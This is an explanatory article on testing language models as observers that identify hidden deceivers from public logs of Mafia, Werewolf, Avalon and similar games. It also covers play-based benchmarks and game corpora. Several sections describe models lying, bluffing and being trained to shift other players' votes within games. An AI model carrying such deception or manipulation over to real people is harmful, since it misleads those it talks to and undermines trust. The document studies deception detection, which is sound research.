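# Testing whether language models can identify hidden roles and deceivers from the public record of social games

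## Hidden-role games and the observer's task

In a hidden-role game, also called a social deduction game, players receive secret roles on opposing teams and try to work out each other's roles. A small hidden team knows its own members and tries to pass as part of the majority, whose players start out knowing only their own roles. Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon all follow this pattern. Since about 2023, researchers have been giving records of such games to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asking them to name the hidden team. In this setup, called an observer test, the model does not play the game but answers from what everyone at the table could see and hear.

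### The rules of Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, devised Mafia in 1986. The basic version has two roles, mafia and bystanders (also called townsfolk or villagers), and alternates between night and day. At night the mafia confer in secret and kill one player. In the morning everyone learns who died, and the survivors discuss it and vote openly on whom to eliminate. In many versions a moderator then announces the role of the player voted out. The bystanders win by voting out every mafioso. The mafia win as soon as they equal the surviving bystanders in number, so one wrong vote can end a small game.

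Werewolf is Mafia with wolves instead of mafiosi, though groups who play it tend to add special roles. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese matches with twelve players: three ordinary wolves, a "wolf king", four ordinary villagers, and one each of seer, witch, hunter and guard. The seer can inspect other players and learn their side. Wolves sometimes claim to be the seer, and an observer has to reason differently about a log with two rival claims than about one with none.

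Avalon has no killing during play, so everyone stays in the game until the end. Don Eskridge designed it, and it was released in 2012. Its five to ten players are divided into good and evil, with good in the majority. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a round as follows. A leader proposes a team for a mission, and all players vote on the proposal publicly. If a strict majority approves, the team goes; otherwise the next leader proposes another. Each team member then secretly plays a pass or a fail card. One fail card is usually enough to make the mission fail, and the players see how many fail cards there were but not who played them. Good players always play pass. Evil players may play fail, or play pass to hide their role. Evil wins the game if three of the five missions fail.

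The good side wins the game with three successes, but in the full game an evil player, the Assassin, then gets one guess at which good player is Merlin, and a correct guess wins the game for evil. Merlin knows who is evil, so he has to steer the others discreetly. Researchers who care mainly about detection often drop these two roles. The six-player game in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) has four good players, two evil ones and no special roles. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-player version with three good players and two evil ones.

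### A six-player game from the outside

The following game of Mafia is invented. There are six players, two of them mafia, and no special roles. The mafia may kill only bystanders, and the moderator announces the role of anyone the group votes out. The log stops just before the final vote.

| Line | Phase | What every player saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night 1 | Cleo dies. |
| 2 | Day 1 | Ana wants everyone to name one suspect. |
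| 3 | Day 1 | Dev thinks it is too early to accuse anybody. |
| 4 | Day 1 | Ben calls that stalling and accuses Dev. |
| 5 | Day 1 | Fay finds Ben too quick to accuse and suspects him instead. |
| 6 | Day 1 | Eli has no idea and will go along with Ben. |
| 7 | Day 1 | Ana, Ben and Eli vote against Dev. Dev and Fay vote against Ben. Dev is out. |
| 8 | Day 1 | The moderator announces that Dev was mafia. |
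| 9 | Night 2 | Ben dies. |
| 10 | Day 2 | Fay admits she was wrong about Ben, and adds that Eli only ever follows others. |
| 11 | Day 2 | Eli answers that Fay voted with Dev. |
| 12 | Day 2 | Ana cannot decide between them. |

Dev and Fay were the mafia. With that known, several lines read differently:

| Line | The same moment with the roles revealed |
|---|---|
| 3 | Dev knows everyone's role and pretends that nobody can know anything yet. |
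| 5 | Fay draws suspicion away from her partner and onto a man she knows to be a bystander. |
| 6 | Eli, a bystander, really has no idea. |
| 7 | The two mafiosi vote together and lose by one vote. |
| 9 | Fay, now alone, kills the player who led the case against Dev. |
| 10 | Fay was never wrong about Ben. Her remark about Eli is fair. |
| 12 | Ana, a bystander, is honestly unsure. |

An outsider could have worked out from lines 1 and 9 that Cleo and Ben were not mafia, because under these rules the mafia cannot kill their own members, and could have determined Dev's role from line 8. That leaves one mafioso among Ana, Eli and Fay.

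Line 7 provides most of the remaining evidence. Five players were alive at that vote, two of them mafia, so voting out a bystander would have left two against two and won the game for the mafia. Fay had already turned on Ben. If Ana or Eli had been Dev's partner, a vote against Ben would have won the game immediately, but both voted against Dev. This is strong evidence against Fay but not proof, since people miscount and misplay. Votes are not always so informative. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (De Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) cites a finding by a member of an online Mafia forum that in games for new players, mafiosi join the vote against a fellow mafioso as often as townsfolk do.

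The talk is even weaker evidence. Lines 2, 3, 6 and 12 could all come from either side. For line 3, Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, found real mafia players pleading that it was too early to tell, but a bystander on the first day has good reason to say the same thing and mean it. Both sides also make accusations, mafiosi to deflect suspicion and bystanders because their job is to find the mafia. A language model can mistake a bystander's accusations for a mafioso's. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a prompted model called the Mafia Detector has to name the two mafiosi in each game. In one game they were Stevie and River, but the detector answered Elliot and River, giving as one reason that Elliot kept naming two other players as suspects.

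Avalon provides firmer evidence during play than plain Mafia does. In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025) sort the contents of a game log by how much they prove. If a mission produced *f* fail cards, at least *f* members of its team are evil, and this rules out any role assignment with fewer. Votes on teams and remarks that somebody looks suspicious only make some assignments more or less likely.

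### The observer test defined

An observer test has an input, a question, a required form of answer and a known truth to check the answer against.

The model is given the rules of the game and the public log up to a cut-off, which is line 12 in the sample game. The log contains everything that all players could see or hear: speech, votes, deaths and, in Avalon, team proposals and mission results. It excludes the mafia's night-time conversation. Some researchers add what one player privately knows, which changes the viewpoint of the test. Xu and colleagues call the version with only public evidence the "objective" view.

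The model must identify the members of the hidden team. Let $P$ be the set of players, $H \subset P$ the hidden team with $k$ members, and $L_t$ the public log up to cut-off $t$. The model receives the rules, $k$ and $L_t$, and guesses a team $\hat{H}$ of size $k$, which the tester compares with $H$. In the sample game, $k = 2$ and $H$ = {Dev, Fay}.

Studies also differ in the kind of answer they ask the model to give. In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) ask for the roles of all six players, given the chat and the state of the game. Their prompt states that there are two evil players, includes the log and the current team proposal, and asks for a list without explanation. Software then checks that every player has a valid role, and sends the model an error message if the list is incomplete. Xu and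 colleagues ask for a probability for each combination of player and role, as well as the single most likely assignment.

In all of these, the model's answer has no effect on the game. The model does not speak, vote or go on missions, and the players in the log never learn its answer.

### Why researchers use games

Outside games, it is hard to find deception where anyone can establish the truth. Few people report their own malicious lies. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of work on detecting deception in text by computer. Only 36, about 12%, used statements that someone could verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 110, experimenters told some people to lie and others to be truthful, and largely trusted them to comply. In 75 more, researchers inferred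 which statements were deceptive from sources like court decisions or the impressions of human raters, who are poor judges of lying. Public datasets show a similar pattern. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, collected 41 datasets, including two collections of Mafia games, and put 7 in the top class for verifiable truth.

In a hidden-role game, a moderator or a computer assigns the roles, so the correct answers are fixed before anyone speaks. De Ruiter and Kachergis point out that because the assignment is random, a program can't easily succeed by recognising types of people. A program trained to recognise negative film reviews may instead learn the style of the sort of person who writes them, but that shortcut is much harder to take in Mafia, where the same person can be a mafioso one week and a bystander the next.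 The incentives are also clear, since the mafia gain when others hold false beliefs about who is who and bystanders gain when those beliefs are true.

The deal, however, fixes only each player's role, not the truth of what anyone says. Ibraheem and colleagues distinguish three things that people conflate in everyday speech. A falsehood is a statement that is not true, a lie is a statement the speaker does not believe, and deception is getting someone else to hold a false belief. A mafioso can deceive with true statements, as Fay does when she remarks that Eli only follows others. Cui and colleagues note that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. The answer key for an observer test records that Fay was mafia, but not which of her statements were lies.

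### From trained classifiers to prompted models

Researchers first attempted the task by training a program on labelled games. De Ruiter and Kachergis used games from Mafiascum, a forum founded in 2002 where one in-game day usually lasts two weeks. After cleaning, their corpus held 9,676 documents from 685 games, each document containing what one player wrote in one game. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to twenty hand-picked features, such as pronoun use and sentence length, combined with averaged word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents how a word is typically used.

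The classifier's score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly picked mafia document gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked town document. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.59 on all documents of at least 50 words and 0.65 on those of 5,000 words or more, so there was a faint signal in the writing. (The paper's abstract gives 0.68 for the long documents, but its results table has that figure only for narrower bands of length.) Of eighteen features adapted from earlier deception research, six differed significantly between the teams, four of them in the opposite direction from the earlier findings.

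Ibraheem and colleagues wanted shorter games with simpler rules. They recruited 460 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and had them play text-only Mafia with daytime chats of two and a half minutes. The researchers analyzed 44 games. To isolate language, they ignored the votes and used only what players wrote in the daytime chats. They also excluded players who never wrote anything, because nearly all of them were bystanders and their silence alone would have revealed their role.

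They trained three classifiers on 39 games and tested them on the other five. Two used BERT, a 2018 language model well suited to classifying text. One of these received only the target player's own messages, and the other evaluated each message in the context of everything written before it. The third classifier used GPT-2, an early text generator, which the researchers trained to produce the next message given the conversation so far and the speaker's role. To classify a player, they computed the probability of that player's messages if the player were a mafioso and if the player were a bystander, then used Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with the share of mafiosi among players.

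| Method | Average rank of mafiosi within a game (lower is better) | Accuracy | F1 for mafia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3.4 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| BERT, own messages only | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| BERT, message by message in context | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, working backwards from role | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The rank comes from ordering a game's players from most to least suspicious. F1 combines the proportion of accused players who were mafia with the proportion of mafia who were accused. Using language alone, the two better models ranked mafiosi as more suspicious than bystanders. However, their accuracy scores make them look better than they were. The five test games had 39 players who spoke, 10 of them mafia by the researchers' count, so calling everybody a bystander would also have scored 0.74. An F1 of 0.50 here corresponds to finding five mafiosi and wrongly accusing five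 bystanders, and these numbers are too small to make the difference between 1.8 and 2.0 meaningful. Ibraheem and colleagues judged the models too inaccurate to identify deceivers reliably. In one test game, GPT-2's top suspect, at a probability of 0.98, was a bystander who kept naming and accusing other people. An earlier conference abstract by Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues, *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, reported a classifier with 70.3% accuracy that outperformed the human players.

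Forty-four games are very few to train on. Larger language models made it possible to avoid training, since a tester can put the rules, the log and the question in a prompt. Stepputtis and colleagues did this in 2023 with 20 Avalon games between people. In 2024, Yoo and Kim's *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models* gave GPT-4 the observer's task for the Mafia games that Ibraheem and colleagues had collected. Prompting has since become the usual method, but Saad and colleagues still train a model, the fairly small Qwen3-8B, on generated Avalon games. It writes out its reasoning about each player and then names its suspects, whereas the classifiers of 2022 gave each player a number.

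## What watching a game measures that playing it does not

The more familiar test of a language model on hidden-role games is to let it play and count its wins. An observer test measures only part of what this does, and the last vote of the sample game shows which part. At that point Ana, Eli and Fay are still alive, and Fay is mafia.

Suppose Ana works out from the first day's vote that Fay was Dev's partner. To win, she and Eli must both vote against Fay. But as far as Eli can tell, the remaining mafioso could just as well be Ana, so she has to persuade him while Fay, hiding her own role, tries to turn him against Ana. If Fay is more persuasive, Ana is voted out two to one even though she identified the mafioso correctly. Players can also win by luck. If Ana and Eli each pick a suspect by tossing a coin, there is a one in four chance that they both pick Fay and win without having worked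 out her role.

A bystander's win depends on reading the other players, deciding how to act on that reading, speaking persuasively, and how well everybody else plays. A mafioso also has to hide their role. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) divides these skills into social reading and social influence. Social reading is inferring other players' hidden roles, beliefs or intentions from what they say and do. Social influence is changing what other players believe or how they vote, which includes hiding one's own role. An observer test measures social reading but not influence, because nobody in the game hears the observer's answer.

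### Two contests scored by wins

Blood on the Clocktower is a game like Werewolf in which roles come with special powers. The evil team's leader, the Demon, kills at night, and the good team has to execute the Demon by day. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built a contest called Clocktower Bench around the game. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which came out seven months earlier. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. A 430-point gap predicts that the higher-rated player will win about 92% of games.

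That is a large gap, but it doesn't show how much comes from better bluffing and how much from better deduction. In one game Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be, and accused one of its own teammates, whose power worked even after death. The good team executed him. A good player then used a power to confirm that he had been evil, so the Demon became the most trusted player at the table and went on to win. The loss alone doesn't show whether the good team should have suspected the accuser or whether the bluff would have fooled anyone.

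A second game shows that players can identify the Demon correctly and still make a bad decision. Opus 4.6, playing on the good team, had correctly accused the Demon. One evil player could become the new Demon if the old one died, so she joined the accusers on the condition that, if the game continued after the execution, the group would next execute the player claiming to be the Saint. Evil wins if the village executes a real Saint, and this one was real. The Saint agreed to the deal. An observer asked at that point to name the Demon would have scored full marks by giving the same answer as the village, even though the village was agreeing to a plan that would lose it the game.

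Foaster's Werewolf benchmark gives each model separate Elo ratings as a wolf and as a villager. Seven models faced each other in pairs. Each game had two wolves and four villagers, including a seer and a witch. GPT-5 came first with an overall Elo of 1,492, according to the news site The Decoder.

Rating each side separately is an improvement, because a single rating can hide large differences between players. On the leaderboard of Clocktower Radio, another Blood on the Clocktower contest, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same rating, 1747 and 1743. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. Kimi played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, so neither split is precise. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a tournament of ten models across 22 social games, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the majority side of Resistance, the game from which Avalon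 descends, at 1296. As a Spy in the same game, it was rated 1076, in the middle of the field.

But a villager rating still combines skill at detecting wolves with skill at persuading other players. In one game that Foaster describes, the seer inspected the newly elected mayor, learned that he was a wolf, and announced it in her first turn. The mayor called this a rushed accusation that would divide the village, and the village voted the seer out. The seer already knew the mayor's role but failed to persuade the others, who misjudged her or the mayor, and both failures count as one loss for the villagers. Foaster also records how each player intends to vote before and after every daytime message, and those records come much closer to measuring influence than the win does.

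### Training on wins and training on reading

If a win is such a mixture, it should also be a poor teacher. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement fine-tuning: a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and the training adjusts the model so that its better attempts become more likely. They used small open models, from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Their method compares the attempts within a group. If attempt $g$ earns reward $R_g$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

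$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{R_g - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training pushes the model towards attempts with a positive advantage. When the only reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, everything the model said in a won game gets the same push, including the blunders. In a group where every game ended in a loss, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.

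In the first experiments, the trained model controlled one player, whose role changed from game to game, against fixed opponents, and was rewarded only for winning. In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but its mean over the whole run was only 0.25. In Werewolf, it peaked at 0.88 and ended at 0.38. The model did best in Secret Hitler, in which players elect governments and see which policies they pass, finishing with a reward of around 0.63. The reward barely changed in Spyfall and One Night Werewolf.

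The researchers then changed the reward. The model read part of a game's transcript, and the program rewarded it for correctly naming each player's team in Avalon or the set of wolves in Werewolf. This is essentially an observer test used for training.

| Model | Avalon, early to late in training | Werewolf, early to late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
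| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | run not finished | 0.29 to 0.38 |

Every completed run improved, but these numbers come from training curves rather than from games set aside for testing. They show that the task is learnable, but they don't measure how well the trained models would read new logs. In the Avalon column, a model that called everyone good would score between 57% and 67%, because that is the share of good players in a standard game of five to ten. Qwen2.5-7B began slightly below this baseline and finished clearly above it, while some of the other models beat it by only a small margin.

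There are better reasons to think the models learned something about reading a game. Four Werewolf runs with different random seeds all improved, by between 15 and 36 percentage points. The gains also grew with the amount of evidence. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from about 0.58 to 0.71 when it was shown only the first Avalon mission, and from 0.41 to 0.80 by the third. Before training, the model did worse late in the game, even though it had more evidence. A model that had learned only the answer format, or how many players tend to be evil, would be unlikely to improve in this pattern.

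One experiment shows that rewarding only wins can teach a model to infer hidden roles when a single correct inference can win the game. The researchers went back to this reward but kept the trained model in a single Avalon role throughout. Results stayed noisy for Merlin, the ordinary good player and the ordinary evil player. Only the Assassin improved steadily, and it is the one player who can win a lost game by correctly identifying Merlin. Its messages also became shorter, as it learned to briefly agree with others during the missions and focus on the final guess.

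Training also improved the models' influence over other players, though less evenly. In One Night Werewolf, the model played the Minion, who helps the wolf by trying to draw votes onto somebody else. Over training, the share of votes for the Minion's chosen target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B but by only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B. An Avalon task isolated the effect of a single message. The other players voted on a proposed team, read one statement by the trained model, and voted again. All five models got better at moving the result their way, by 10.6% to 21.3%.

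Zhang and colleagues rewarded reading and influence together, along with intermediate events such as voting out a wolf, and let one model control the entire good side. They logged wins but did not reward them. In nine-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained side also won 72% to 96% of its games against wolves played by models it had not trained against, with 100 games per opponent. But its F1 score for identifying wolves, which balances missed wolves against false accusations, stayed between 0.52 and 0.64. A team of identical copies that votes as a block can apparently win nearly every game with a mediocre idea of who the wolves are, which the win rate alone would not reveal.

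Raters also scored a separate set of nine-player games, some played by the model before this training and some after it. They used a scale of 1 to 5 and did not know which version had played. Average scores rose from 1.35 to 2.25 for social reading and from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination, so the trained model played better but still poorly. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but it also mentions an overlap between its "scalable evaluator" and the opponent model Qwen3.7-Plus, which suggests that a language model gave some of the scores.

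### From belief to vote

A tester can measure reading during play, without training anything, by looking at the votes. A study by He and colleagues compared majority-side votes in six hidden-role games with random choices among the eligible players. As villagers in Werewolves, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast 77% and 76% of their votes against a wolf, compared with about 40% for random voting. The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance, and Qwen3-1.7B, at 16%, did far worse. GPT-4o was the only one of the ten models to beat chance reliably in every game.

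These numbers are useful, but votes are an imperfect measure of what a player has worked out, because some rest on private knowledge. The Werewolves figures include the votes of the seer, who may have inspected a wolf the night before. Resistance has no vote against a person, so the measure is whether a loyal leader proposes a team without a Spy. With three loyal players and two Spies, a random team of two contains a Spy 70% of the time. A loyal leader who joins the team and picks the other member at random lowers this to 50%, because it knows its own role.

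Players also vote for reasons other than suspicion. In one experiment, He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write itself a strategy guide from the rules, and the guide recommended "probe votes", cast to see who defends the target. Villagers who followed it put 48% of their votes on a wolf, down from 68%, and won 40% of their games, down from 63%. The model used its votes less effectively under the new prompt, though its ability to read the other players had not declined.

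Players create the evidence they later have to read, so a weak player can end up with an easier detection task. The strangest example is Insider, in which players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, one player who already knows it steers the questions, and the group then votes on who that was. The best detector was Qwen3-1.7B, which ranked last overall but cast 75% of its votes for the Insider, compared with 25% by chance. It did well because its questions were so bad that the Insider usually had to say the word outright, and the other players then copied one accusation word for word. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, which left no trace of who had known it, and only 27% of their votes were right.

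Another approach is to ask the players directly. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) does this in seven-player games of Mafia. After each public statement, a program copies the conversation each living player has seen, adds a question, such as how the player would rank the others by suspicion, and stores the reply. It leaves both question and reply out of the history the player uses to continue, so that they don't affect the game. As a check, the researchers ran 120 games with the questions and 120 without. The mafia won 84 games with the questions and 89 without, a difference well within chance, though with this many games an effect of ten percentage points could still go unnoticed.

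In 30 Russian-language games between copies of a DeepSeek model, players outside the mafia voted for the person they had just ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 cases, or 86.3%. Random voting would match 23.5% of the time. Belief and vote therefore mostly agree, at least in this model, but they differed in the other 28 cases. In a game that the researchers trace step by step, a player called Gray privately labelled Bailey as a villager and Logan, correctly, as mafia, then voted for Bailey. Counting only votes would suggest that Gray had failed to identify Logan as mafia, when Gray had done so but not acted on it.

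But Gray may not have held a firm belief. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. Most of these disagreements came from introductions and night actions, when there is little evidence. Stated confidence is not a good guide either, since the role guesses that players rated at 80% confidence or more had an average confidence of 89.6% but an accuracy of 61.4%.

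In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model acted on the suggestions of a separate program that updated role probabilities by hand-written rules. They report an agreement between belief and action of only about 0.21. This looks like the opposite result, but it is weak evidence about whether models follow their own suspicions, because the "belief" was the program's.

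### What the observer gives up and gains

An observer can't question the players. If Ana wants to know why Eli followed Ben on the first day, she can ask him and watch how he answers, but a reader of the log can rely only on whatever the players happened to ask. The reader also knows nobody's role in advance. Before the last vote, an outsider has three suspects, while Ana, who knows she is not mafia, has two. Testers can supply this knowledge by giving the model a player's viewpoint.

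Other losses cannot be remedied this way. No player tailors lies to the observer. Fay chooses her words for Ana and Eli, guessing at what each of them already suspects, and a skilled liar would have chosen different words for a different audience. The observer also faces no consequences for a mistake, so an observer who is 60% sure of a suspect can simply write down the name. A player who is equally sure has to consider whether a wrong vote would end the game that night or leave another day to correct it.

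In exchange, every model gets the same input. This matters because opponents affect how easy it is to identify hidden roles. The same trained Werewolf side from Zhang and colleagues identified wolves with an F1 of 0.64 when Qwen3.7-Max played them and 0.52 when Kimi-K2.5 did. If two different models had earned these scores in separate games, a tester would naturally have concluded that one was better at identifying wolves. With a fixed set of logs, a tester can compare two models game by game on the same statements and votes, and later models can take the same test.

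Testing a model as an observer also costs less. Patel spent about $20,000 on model usage for Clocktower Bench, roughly $50 for each ranked game, because every player has to think and speak through every round. An observer needs only one prompt and one answer per log. A new model can join an observer test by reading the logs, whereas in a tournament it has to play a full schedule against the other models, which shifts their ratings. Reading a log doesn't change it, so the tester can ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. The repeated questions in *MafiaScope* suggest this is well worth doing.

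### Whether good readers win

The evidence that models that read a game well also succeed at playing it is uneven. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu had nine models play 90,720 four-player games. Three players receive the same word and the fourth receives a related one. They describe their words, then vote on who the impostor is. Models that identified the impostor more accurately tended to have better outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.61.

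The p-value was 0.17, meaning that if detection and outcome were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up in about one comparison in six. The large number of games does not help, because the correlation is calculated across at most nine models. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.61 across nine models is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.9. It would also give a p-value near 0.08, so Fu's p-value probably comes from fewer models or a different test. Some correlation is also built in, because the players' votes decide the same games in which their accuracy is measured.

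*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) offers stronger evidence from Among Us, a game in which impostors secretly kill crewmates aboard a spaceship and the survivors meet to vote somebody off. The study covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games, in which players report their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting. Models' ratings as crewmates had a correlation of 0.81 with their skill at detecting impostors. With about twenty models, the plausible range for that correlation is roughly 0.57 to 0.92. Ratings as impostors had a correlation of only 0.22 with measured deception. Skill at detecting impostors seems to go with winning as a crewmate, as one would expect.

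Across models, better detection as a crewmate correlated with worse survival as an impostor (−0.62). But Mirakhor took this figure from games in which each model played against copies of itself, so impostors from models that were good at detection faced opponents that were equally good at it. That alone could produce the negative correlation, even if skill at detection does not handicap an impostor.

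If models that read other players better also win more, that doesn't show that the reading causes the wins, since a generally stronger model may do both better. A better test keeps the model the same and changes how it reads the other players. Zhang and colleagues tried this with prompts that made good-side players in Werewolf write down their beliefs about hidden roles, plan what effect they wanted to have on the others, or do both.

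| Model | Neither | Beliefs only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Writing down beliefs raised every model's win rate, though some of the differences are too small to trust. Planning how to influence other players without writing down beliefs nearly halved Qwen3-4B's wins. That makes sense if a player who persuades the group of a wrong suspicion does more damage than one nobody listens to. The Avalon agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* is consistent with this. It uses a separate probabilistic model to infer roles and the language model to talk, and it has beaten human players.

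When Gao and colleagues showed players the role probabilities from their separate program, the good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 paired games. Yet showing the probabilities only to the wolves helped the good side more than showing them only to the good side. Gao and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but the result suggests that when players win more after receiving better beliefs, it may not be because they use them.

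None of these studies compared a separate observer score with results in play. Fu and Mirakhor measured detection by players who had a role, had taken part in the conversation and could affect what came next. A direct test would be to have the same models read a fixed set of logs and play a tournament, then compare the two rankings separately for each side. The Among Us figures give some reason to expect the rankings to agree for the majority side, but a model that ranks first at reading logs could still be very bad at lying when it plays.

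## Choosing or generating the game logs

To test several models on the same games, a tester needs logs. People can play the games, language models can play them, or a program can generate the logs by rule. The choice affects what a score means, because the lies differ between these sources.

| Who produces the log | What is realistic | What the tester controls | What is distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
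| People | Real motives, mistakes, jokes and lies | The rules and the chat format, but not how anyone plays | Careless players, few games, and logs that models may have seen in training |
| Language models | Whole conversations with claims, accusations and votes | The rules, the number of games and which model plays which role | The wording and habits of the models that played |
| Rules | The logic of conflicting claims | Everything, including whether the log proves the answer | No natural conversation, and lies that follow a formula |

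### Games played by people

Ibraheem and colleagues recruited 460 people for their Mafia corpus, and 421 of them appear in its 44 games, 87 as mafiosi and 334 as bystanders. Most games had nine or ten players, and games averaged about 49 messages. Everyone passed a quiz on the rules and played under a fake name. Participants were paid $2.50 for completing the task plus $5 an hour for time spent waiting, so nobody earned more by lying well. Some players hardly took part, and 72 never wrote a message. *Hidden in Plain Text*, which reuses the corpus, treats some games as invalid because people did not vote or had technical problems.

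Avalon-NLU, the corpus of Stepputtis and colleagues, has fewer games but much more talk in each. Its six-player games contain 2,384 messages, or 119 per game. The games lasted 72 minutes on average, ranging from 18 minutes to over three hours. Players typed in turn, with a time limit, so the log holds everything they said to each other. They also labelled the persuasion strategy behind each of their own messages and recorded their guesses about the other players' roles. These annotations are useful, but people don't normally classify their own arguments while playing. The researchers then corrected the spelling and replaced names with player numbers.

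Avalon-NLU probably has 20 games, although Xu and colleagues give 21 in *CSP4SDG*, which is likely a slip. The corpus's own paper gives 20, as do Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) on their project page, *Avalon Dataset*, and Saad and colleagues, who tested their detector on the corpus. The other figures in the corpus's paper also fit 20: good won 7 games and evil won 13, and 2,384 messages at 119 per game makes about 20 games.

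AvalonLogs is far larger, with 12,699 games of five to ten players, but it has no dialogue. According to the GitHub page of WhoaWhoa, which published the logs as *Avalon: The Resistance Logs*, they come from a website for friends who play in person or by video call, so the players talked out loud and the site stored only what they clicked. A tester can use these logs to see what a model infers from votes and missions, but not how it interprets conversation.

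InMind-Avalon, described in *InMind* (2025), has 30 six-player games involving 73 experienced players in total. One of them, picked at random, took part in every session, playing in 25 and observing 5. This design suits the researchers' goal of studying one person's way of reasoning, but in a general observer test it would give that person's play far too much weight.

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WereBench, which is built from a televised Werewolf show and is the largest collection of recorded talk among the newer corpora. The table also includes the Mafiascum forum games that De Ruiter and Kachergis used.

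| Corpus | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia, Ibraheem and colleagues | 44 games, 421 people | Typed chat, votes, eliminations, roles |
| Avalon-NLU | 20 games, 30 people | Typed chat, votes, missions, roles, players' beliefs, labels for persuasion and lies |
| InMind-Avalon | 30 games, 73 people | 884 player turns, roles, one player's notes on strategy |
| WereBench | Over 80 games, 48 people | Video, transcribed speech, votes, roles, a host's recap |
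| Mafiascum | 685 games | Forum posts and roles |
| AvalonLogs | 12,699 games | Votes, missions, roles and the Assassin's guess, without talk |

### Building questions from televised Werewolf

WereBench uses games from the show *Panda Kill*, which is available on YouTube and Bilibili. The games cover 15 rule variants and 30 roles. Software transcribed the speech, and annotators matched each speech to a player and reconstructed the votes and public announcements. In a four-hour sample, about 8% of the transcribed words were wrong before correction and 5% after. The paper also reports 32.4 million tokens (word fragments) of speech, which can't be right for a little over 100 hours of video, since it would mean about 90 tokens a second.

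Song and colleagues build most of their questions from decisive moments in the play of the winning side's most valuable player. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules, the public record and the speeches up to that moment, and it drafts a question from that player's viewpoint. The right answer paraphrases what the player said or did next. Gemini produces some wrong answers by solving an altered version of the situation, for instance with one or two roles changed or an important clue removed, and others by reasoning from a deliberate bias, such as trusting a player for being friendly. People check the options, and the tested model then chooses one of nine.

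A model scores on these questions by agreeing with a successful player, who may be a wolf. In one question, the right answer is for a wolf to publicly name the last two villagers with special powers. This hints that a fellow wolf should reveal himself, which ends the day and lets the wolves kill again. A model could get this question wrong and still identify every wolf.

Two further tasks give the model no list of options. In one, the model names the player that the most valuable player voted against. In the other, it names the members of the opposing side. The tester compares this second answer with the real roles, so this task is the closest of them all to an observer test. For both parts, Song and colleagues withhold the hidden roles and the host's commentary.

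Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72 on the multiple-choice questions, and DeepSeek-R1 came second with 0.61. Gemini had written the questions and most of the wrong options, which may explain some of its lead. GPT-5-nano scored 0.32, compared with 0.11 for guessing among nine options, though the paper describes its score as close to random. On identifying the opposing side, GPT-5 came first with 0.62, Gemini came fifth with 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.43.

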